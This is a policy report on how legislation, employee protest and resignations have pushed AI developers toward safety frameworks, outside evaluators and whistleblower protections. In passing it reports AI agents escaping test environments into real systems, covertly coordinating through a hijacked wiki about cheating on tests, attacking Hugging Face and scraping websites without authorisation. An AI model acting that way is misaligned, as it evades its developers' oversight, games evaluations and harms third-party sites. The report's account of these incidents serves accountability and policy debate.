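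Other federal involvement has been even less public. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release, and a federal testing centre has agreements with five companies to do this. A nonprofit watchdog has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Officials who can inspect a model privately have less reason to insist on a published plan, and national security gives them a reason to prefer secrecy.

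### The reply from defenders of private pressure

Defenders of private pressure can point out that the companies wrote frameworks first and governments copied them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The Seoul commitments called for the same kind of document from other companies, and SB 53 made it compulsory. In mid-2025, Anthropic also published model transparency rules intended to influence the state bills that legislators were debating. CSIS finds that the toughest bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. On this account, anyone who persuades a leading developer to publish something new today is helping to shape the law a few years from now.

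The same outsiders also took part in several of these processes. Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped lead the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Many campaign groups worked on both the code and the American bills. SB 53 and SB 315 include whistleblower protections, which staff had demanded.

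This is a good answer to anyone who thinks private pressure achieves nothing, but a weaker one to the view that only governments get plans published, because supporters of that view already accept that private actors prepare laws. An expert who drafts a clause still needs a legislature to pass it. More than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

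The companies have also lobbied governments successfully. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. They added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Wiener now thinks it was a mistake to narrow California's law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Bonta's suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. At the federal level, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI. The donation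 may not have bought lenient terms, but it is a reason to doubt that the government should be the only check on the industry.

The best reply is that a framework required by law is still not a safety plan. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they will keep a model from causing a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This includes the risk of losing control of the model. But a company could fully comply with SB 53 without saying how it would align or govern a superintelligence. CSIS itself describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator, and cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in which only Anthropic scored as high as a B- for keeping the Seoul commitments.

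The claim that only governments get plans published goes beyond the evidence, since no government has got one published either. Governments have been better than anyone else at getting reluctant companies to publish frameworks. In the best example, Meta published its framework after a public promise and a deadline, with no fine involved. But no government has yet asked for a plan that goes all the way to superintelligence. California could require one by adding a few subjects to the list that SB 53 already makes developers cover, though the industry would surely fight that amendment as hard as it fought the audits.

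## Have employee letters and resignations changed what companies do?

Staff at AI companies have been protesting in public since at least 2018, and some of their protests have worked. Most of the concessions they won concern what a company could make them work on or stop them from saying, and none is a safety plan.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google took a contract to help the Pentagon build Project Maven, a system that uses machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. The next month The New York Times published a letter in which staff told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project at once, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually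 signed, just under 5 per cent of the 85,000 at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen resigned.

On 1 June an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and any technology likely to cause overall harm or to breach human rights. Staff got most of what they had asked for about two months after their letter became public, but Google did not end the contract early and said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

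The rival explanations are weak. No law required Google to do this, and the press was mostly covering the staff revolt. Google may have given in because it cost so little: the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to the company, less than 0.01 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2017. But emails that The Intercept obtained suggest that executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The principles also affected at least one much larger decision. In October 2018 Google stayed out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit them. (It also lacked some of the certifications.)

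On 4 February 2025, nearly six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google removed the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to the global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead in AI. On the same day, Google DeepMind published an updated version of its frontier safety framework. Google therefore dropped a promise its staff had won but renewed one it had also made to governments in Seoul, which is some support for the view that governments are better at getting companies to keep their promises.

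By then Google's staff had already tried again and failed. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 per cent of its workforce, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. TIME reported in August that signatories said they had received no meaningful response. About the same share had signed in 2018, so the size of the protest can't explain the different result. More likely, Google had become less afraid of its staff. The technology industry had been through two years of layoffs, and a month before the letter Google had fired dozens of people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

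### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI backed down much faster, in six days, over the agreements it made people sign when they left. These barred former staff for life from criticizing the company, and also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Vox reported this on 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, announced they were leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who would soon sign the right-to-warn letter, had refused to sign his agreement that spring. He expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

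Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had been fixing its paperwork for about a month. Vox then published documents that made it hard to believe he hadn't known. They included incorporation papers he had signed in 2023, which gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity. They also showed that OpenAI had given at least two departing employees only seven days to sign. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides.

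This happened without a petition. A few former employees objected, at least one accepted a large loss rather than sign, and somebody gave a reporter the documents. OpenAI's response matched their complaint almost exactly. If Altman was right that the company had already started to fix its paperwork, part of the change came before the pressure. But new forms for future leavers would not release people who had already signed the old ones, and OpenAI has no known plan from before the story appeared to release them.

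Staff contributed to this change, but they needed the press. The agreements had been in use for years before Vox wrote about them, and Vox would have had no story without people who were willing to talk. The release from those agreements is probably the most durable thing staff have won, since a company that has released someone from a contract can't easily bind them again. Twelve days later, five former OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter by name, which would have been much riskier in April.

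Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also changed its practices. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, responded to a complaint on LessWrong by admitting that Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, mostly in severance agreements. He wrote that the company had never tied them to equity, would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern, and had been removing them since 1 June. That was three days before the right-to-warn letter came out, so the letter can't have started the process, though the scandal at OpenAI the week before may well have. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote a similar promise into its frontier safety framework. No public campaign by Anthropic's staff is known to have asked for any of these changes.

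### After the right-to-warn letter

OpenAI told reporters on the day the letter appeared that it already had an anonymous hotline, so the hotline doesn't count as a concession. The published policy might, but it came four months later, after many other events that could also have prompted it.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Several senators wrote to Altman to ask how the company treated people who raised concerns. Their questions gave OpenAI a reason to publish a policy, separate from pressure by employees. But the senators were partly reacting to what former staff had revealed, so some of this pressure came indirectly from the same campaign.

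OpenAI had largely met the first demand, an end to agreements that bar criticism, before the letter came out. The policy partly met the second, an anonymous way to raise concerns, but it lacked the channel run by an independent organization that the signatories had requested. It also did not promise to refrain from retaliating against people who published confidential information after other channels had failed. The staff campaign can therefore be counted only as a contributing factor in the company's changes.

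Two of the signatories had worked at Google, which had no scandal over exit agreements. The letter alone, without embarrassing documents or the involvement of senators, had no visible effect there, and two years later Google had still not published its whistleblowing policy.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative is a nonprofit that supports people who want to report dangers inside AI companies. In the summer of 2025, it and a coalition of other organizations and academics called on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then to publish evidence that the policies worked. The first request is very modest, since every large company has some such policy and publishing it reveals nothing useful to competitors.

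Only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began. By June 2026, Anthropic was the only other company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published one. At most one company, therefore, published its policy because of the campaign in its first year. No company has met the second request in full.

California's SB 53 is the main alternative explanation for Anthropic's decision to publish its internal reporting policy. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. A company that has to build such a channel anyway has less reason to hide it. But the law doesn't require companies to publish the policy, and it also applies to Google and Meta. It therefore helps explain why Anthropic had a policy worth publishing, but not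 why it published it. The Institute's index gave companies another reason to publish, alongside the campaign, because it rewards publication.

This pressure came more from people acting on employees' behalf than from employees themselves. Karl Koch, who leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has since become less patient with voluntary measures. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) cites OpenAI's October firings as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, so publishing one does not guarantee that a company will treat its critics well.

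### Jacob Coxon and the September 2026 pledges

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days later both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.

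That looks like the greatest success any single employee has had, but several kinds of pressure reached the companies at almost the same time, so whether the employee caused the change depends on the order of events.

1. In late July, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.
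2. On Friday 4 September, outside researchers reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about cheating on tests, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) recounts.
3. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Coxon resigned.
4. On 9 September, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that researchers had found at least 12 more affected websites.
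5. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that committed his company to embedded evaluators. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.
6. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."
7. By 18 September, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton had set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).
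8. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House accord, which promised outside audits.

The accord came too late to have caused the pledges, although the companies may have known that something like it was coming. The summer's security incidents and the rivalry between the two companies are much more likely causes.

### What Coxon's resignation changed at Anthropic

Anthropic promised to give a team of outsiders ongoing access to the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, adds that the team would see whatever Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams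 see and could publish its findings without the company's editorial control.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written that week, compares Coxon's text with Amodei's. Coxon thought the solution might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and he objected to private companies making such decisions by themselves. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and his company went on setting its own pace. The blogger concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon and that the agreement changed nothing. The first claim is too harsh, since a company that lets outsiders publish what they find is taking a real risk. But the company's action was a poor match for what Coxon had suggested.

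Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, neither of which is the resignation. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks every developer should act as though the attack had been its own failure.

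Anthropic had been moving this way for months. It called for an internationally coordinated pause mechanism in June. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that by late July Amodei had proposed a public agency that could test frontier models and stop a dangerous release. His essay links to the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* and borrows its language, but he had signed that statement himself, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. Four days is very little time to design a scheme that gives outsiders this much access, though it is long enough to decide to announce one.

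But the incidents don't explain the date of Amodei's essay. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack more than seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic had not offered anyone permanent access in that time. Coxon, by contrast, accused Anthropic directly in his posts, and his colleagues backed him up. Two Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic has always presented itself as the careful company, so it needed to respond quickly.

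An earlier resignation helps to separate the two causes. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar warning, and no comparable pledge is known to have followed. His post had about a million views, compared with 169 million for Coxon's by 13 September. The blogger attributes the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. The summer's incidents must have mattered too, since by September several AI systems that ignored their makers had been in the news, whereas in February readers had to imagine one. Politicians were also paying attention, and a voluntary pledge is one way to make legislation look unnecessary. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

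Most likely, the incidents and the speed of progress determined what Anthropic promised, and Coxon's resignation contributed by affecting when it made the promise. A draft agreement with an evaluator dated before 8 September would weaken even the claim about timing, while an internal message from 9 September proposing the idea for the first time would greatly strengthen it. Neither is public. Anthropic has at least acted on the pledge. Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

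The blogger reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and left before any of his shares had vested. Critics emphasized how little he could have seen there, but he also had less to lose than colleagues who had been accumulating shares for years. He worked on making models more capable, so the objection that staff lack leverage because companies can manage without their safety researchers doesn't apply to him.

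The episode also came closer to revealing the state of a company's safety plan than any staff letter has. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarizes this as having no plan yet, which goes a little further than Hubinger's words, since a company can have a plan and doubt that it will work. Either way, the head of alignment science at the industry's best-rated developer had told the public not to assume the problem was under control. In a published safety plan, the company would have to say the same thing and explain what it intended to do about it.

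### Why Altman followed

Competition best explains OpenAI's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman made it in response to Anthropic's (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have looked very bad if only Anthropic had let inspectors in. Coxon had criticized OpenAI as well, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the time called for "extreme caution". But nothing suggests that Altman would have made this promise that Saturday if Amodei had not made it first.

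Anthropic more or less intended this. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and the others copy it so as not to lose out. In his November essay, he gives future staff a central part in this strategy. Anthropic has recruited many people who chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

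This is the best testimony so far that candidates have influence, because it comes from a chief executive who has watched the hiring market for years. But it also flatters him, and he doesn't name a specific practice or company. Jan Leike's career partly fits the theory. He left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and was working for Anthropic by the end of that month. OpenAI announced a new safety committee of its board eleven days after his complaint. But it was also starting to train its next model and dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements, so the committee is weak evidence that his departure changed anything.

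If rivals copy each other this readily, staff at one company can influence another by persuading their own employer first, though the copies can be poor. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI signed up its first four assessors in November, it credited the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised.

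### Who made OpenAI disclose more incidents

OpenAI also became more open about its agents that September, but the credit for that belongs to outsiders rather than Coxon. In July OpenAI had described the attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged that the same agents had targeted other sites less seriously. It had not mentioned the German wiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found those edits four days before Coxon resigned. Others then traced agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, to text-sharing sites, and to Vanderbilt University's statistics page, which had recorded tens of thousands of visits to a single news article.

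*OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company that had started looking only days earlier, found that agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

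No employees are known to have publicly demanded any of these disclosures. This counts somewhat against the right-to-warn argument, because a few volunteers held a developer to account by reading public web pages, while any employees who knew about the wiki kept quiet. The volunteers could do this only because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. If a model deceives its developer entirely within the company's own systems, outsiders will have no edit history to examine.

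### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

The next prominent resignation had much less effect. David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that its failures become more dangerous as the technology becomes more capable. One example he gave was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

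Robinson knew far more than Coxon about what OpenAI tells the public and what it leaves out, so he was well placed to say what a safety plan should contain. No change at OpenAI is yet known to have followed his essay. The company appointed assessors in November, but it had promised to do so before he left. Two months is a short time to adopt anything like nuclear safeguards, and within days the company was busy with a new dispute, when it fired three other safety researchers.

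### What staff have won

Staff have been most successful when they asked for something an executive could grant with a single decision. Google could decline to renew a contract, and OpenAI could write to its former employees. Both demands were easy to state and check, and the companies lost little by agreeing. Coxon and Robinson instead gave warnings, which a chief executive can endorse publicly without acting on them.

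No frontier safety framework is known to have come out of a staff campaign. Employees write these documents, and some must have argued hard for them in private, but according to the public record, they came from the companies' own initiative and the Seoul summit. The closest thing to an exception is a speech right in Anthropic's framework, which promises not to use contracts to silence people with safety concerns.

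The table leaves out the July 2026 statement because it asked nothing of the companies. It includes the 2023 letter about Altman for comparison.

| Case | Who applied pressure | What the company did | Strongest rival cause | Kind of gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | Dropped the contract and pledged not to build weapons, within about two months; deleted the pledge in 2025 | The contract was small | Limit on products | Moved the company, until 2025 |
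| OpenAI, Altman's firing, 2023 | 747 staff | Brought him back within five days | Investors and Microsoft | Change of leadership | Contributed |
| OpenAI, exit agreements, 2024 | A few former staff | Released former staff within six days | Press coverage | Speech right | Contributed |
| Google DeepMind, military contracts, 2024 | Nearly 200 staff | Nothing known that fits the demand | None needed | None | No visible effect |
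| OpenAI, right to warn, 2024 | 13 current and former staff of two companies | Published a policy after four months; still online | Exit-agreement scandal, senators | Process document | Contributed |
| Google, right to warn, 2024 | The same 13 | Had published no policy two years later | None needed | None | No visible effect |
| Anthropic, whistleblowing policy, 2025–26 | An outside nonprofit and its allies | Published its policy within a year | SB 53, the *AI Safety Index* | Process document | Contributed |
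| Anthropic, Coxon's resignation, 2026 | One researcher, backed by colleagues | Promised evaluators access after four days; they had started by November | The summer's incidents | Outside access | Contributed |
| OpenAI, Coxon's resignation, 2026 | The same researcher | Made a similar promise on the same day as Anthropic | Anthropic's pledge | Outside access | Contributed at most |
| OpenAI, Robinson's resignation, 2026 | One former transparency lead | Nothing known in two months | None needed | None | No visible effect |
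| Any developer, full safety plan | No known public staff campaign | Nothing to judge | None needed | None | Untested |

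## Can employees speak without losing their jobs?

Jacob Coxon had already resigned when he accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and the people who fought OpenAI's exit agreements were mostly former staff. Employees who want to keep their jobs take a greater risk by speaking out. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so critics are safe only if the law treats their criticism as a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger that the employer may not punish them for making.

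Two recent disputes show how hard it is to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a California lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (*Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The public can't see the evidence in either dispute. In court, the outcome would depend largely on which side has to prove its version.

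### How SB 53 protects whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. It took effect in January 2026, too late to protect Kim. Whether an employee is protected depends on their job, the danger they report and who receives the report.

1. **The job.** The chapter protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.
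2. **The danger.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The other is that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency.
3. **The recipient.** The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

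A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in SB 53's publication rules. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

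If a report meets these conditions, the developer may not punish the employee for it, or use a contract or policy to prevent it.

Covered employees can also report anonymously through the internal channel that SB 53 requires the largest developers to run. They need only believe in good faith that their information points to one of the same two problems. The company must give monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

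An employee who sues has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten colleagues into silence. If the judge grants the order, an appeal does not suspend it. If the employee wins the case, the court can make the developer pay their legal fees.

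Staff in other jobs have some protection too. An older section of the Labor Code lets any employee report a breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection now matters much more, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

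If a developer's framework promises a particular test before staff use a new model internally, and the company skips it, an engineer on any team could safely report this to the Attorney General. If the framework had never mentioned the test, only a covered employee could safely report its absence, and only with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Every precise commitment therefore adds to what staff can safely report. This gives employees a good reason to want their company to publish more, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the wording vague.

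### Where SB 53 stops

The whistleblower chapter does not protect contractors or the employees of outside evaluators. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to test for dangerous abilities, so some of the people most likely to find a problem are unprotected.

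The meaning of "covered employee" is also unclear. LawAI thinks a court could read it to include anyone with security duties, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. An employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing which reading a court will choose.

Much dangerous conduct breaks no law and also falls below SB 53's threshold. According to LawAI, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to one person. SB 53's threshold also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out, and lawful activity by the federal government. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the exclusion for government activity, citing the harm from lawful atomic tests in Nevada. An Anthropic employee who objected to a lawful military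 use of Claude, the subject of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, could not rely on this part of SB 53.

The list of recipients is short. It may not include members of Congress, since it is unclear whether they count as a "federal authority", and it excludes the press even if the danger is imminent.

The penalties are also small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is about 24 seconds of OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue. A lawsuit could cost far more, though how much more is disputed. LawAI says a successful employee would be entitled to damages under existing law. Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages and still permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

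Even if an employee can report a risk without losing their job, the report may achieve little. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if the developer has broken no law.

### Europe's directive and the bill in Congress

European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers, as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which LawAI considers useful in an industry where both spouses often work on AI. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

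A person reporting a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Organizations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer dismisses someone who has reported a breach, it must prove that it had other reasons. The directive also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

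People can also report directly to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted online channel that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office reply without learning who the sender is. No public figures on its use are known.

The directive covers breaches of the law but not dangerous conduct that is lawful. This gap is narrower for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach. Geography is a bigger limitation, because many of the researchers who build frontier models work in California. They can report concerns to the AI Office, but if they are fired for it, a European court probably can't get them their jobs back.

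Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. An employee who won a case would get the job back with double back pay, and a company couldn't use a contract to remove these rights.

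Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to amend it. They object most to a phrase that protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and a company could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response, however feeble. The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported a violation of SB 53. Nor does it clearly protect unvested equity, which for a senior researcher may be worth more than the salary, or staff whose right to live in the United States depends on the job.

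The bill went to a Senate committee in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower provisions. Binding AI rules have met resistance in the Senate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans there blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September. As of early December, none of these federal whistleblower protections is known to have become law.

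| | SB 53 and California's Labor Code | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protects staff outside risk roles | Only if they report a breach of the law | Yes | Yes |
| Protects an outside evaluator's staff | No | Yes, if the evaluator works for the developer as a contractor or supplier | Mostly no |
| Protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct | Only catastrophic risks, and only by covered employees | Mostly no | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
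| Protects telling an outside evaluator | No | No | No |
| Protects telling the press | No | As a last resort | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Not passed |

None of the three sets of rules protects an employee for giving information to an outside evaluator. That omission became important in October 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At OpenAI's request, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety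 cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News. It has not said publicly what information was involved or what each person did with it. An employer can have fair reasons for withholding these details, including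 the privacy of the people concerned and the sensitivity of the information.

The three each report hearing a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him, though not in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company objected that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

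Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, Wang, Korbak and colleagues say she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

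In the letter, the three say their outside contacts were part of their work and within the company's norms at the time. Balesni says he consulted his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own efforts. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

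These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have sent METR something he believed his job required and still have broken a rule. According to the letter, company policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". The important questions are therefore what the rules were on the day he shared the information and whether anyone had told him about them. OpenAI could answer both questions by publishing the relevant policy with its date, which would reveal much less than publishing what he sent.

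The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from outside evaluation. OpenAI appointed assessors in November, so it has not withdrawn completely. As of early December 2026, there is no known lawsuit or official finding about the firings.

### How the dismissals fit SB 53's tests

The public facts aren't enough to decide whether OpenAI broke SB 53, but they do show where a claim would be strong or weak.

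OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and all three people worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a real case of AI agents getting out of control, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that they weren't responsible for addressing such risks. Wang's position depends more on what her work on safety cases involved. Each would also need an employment contract under California law.

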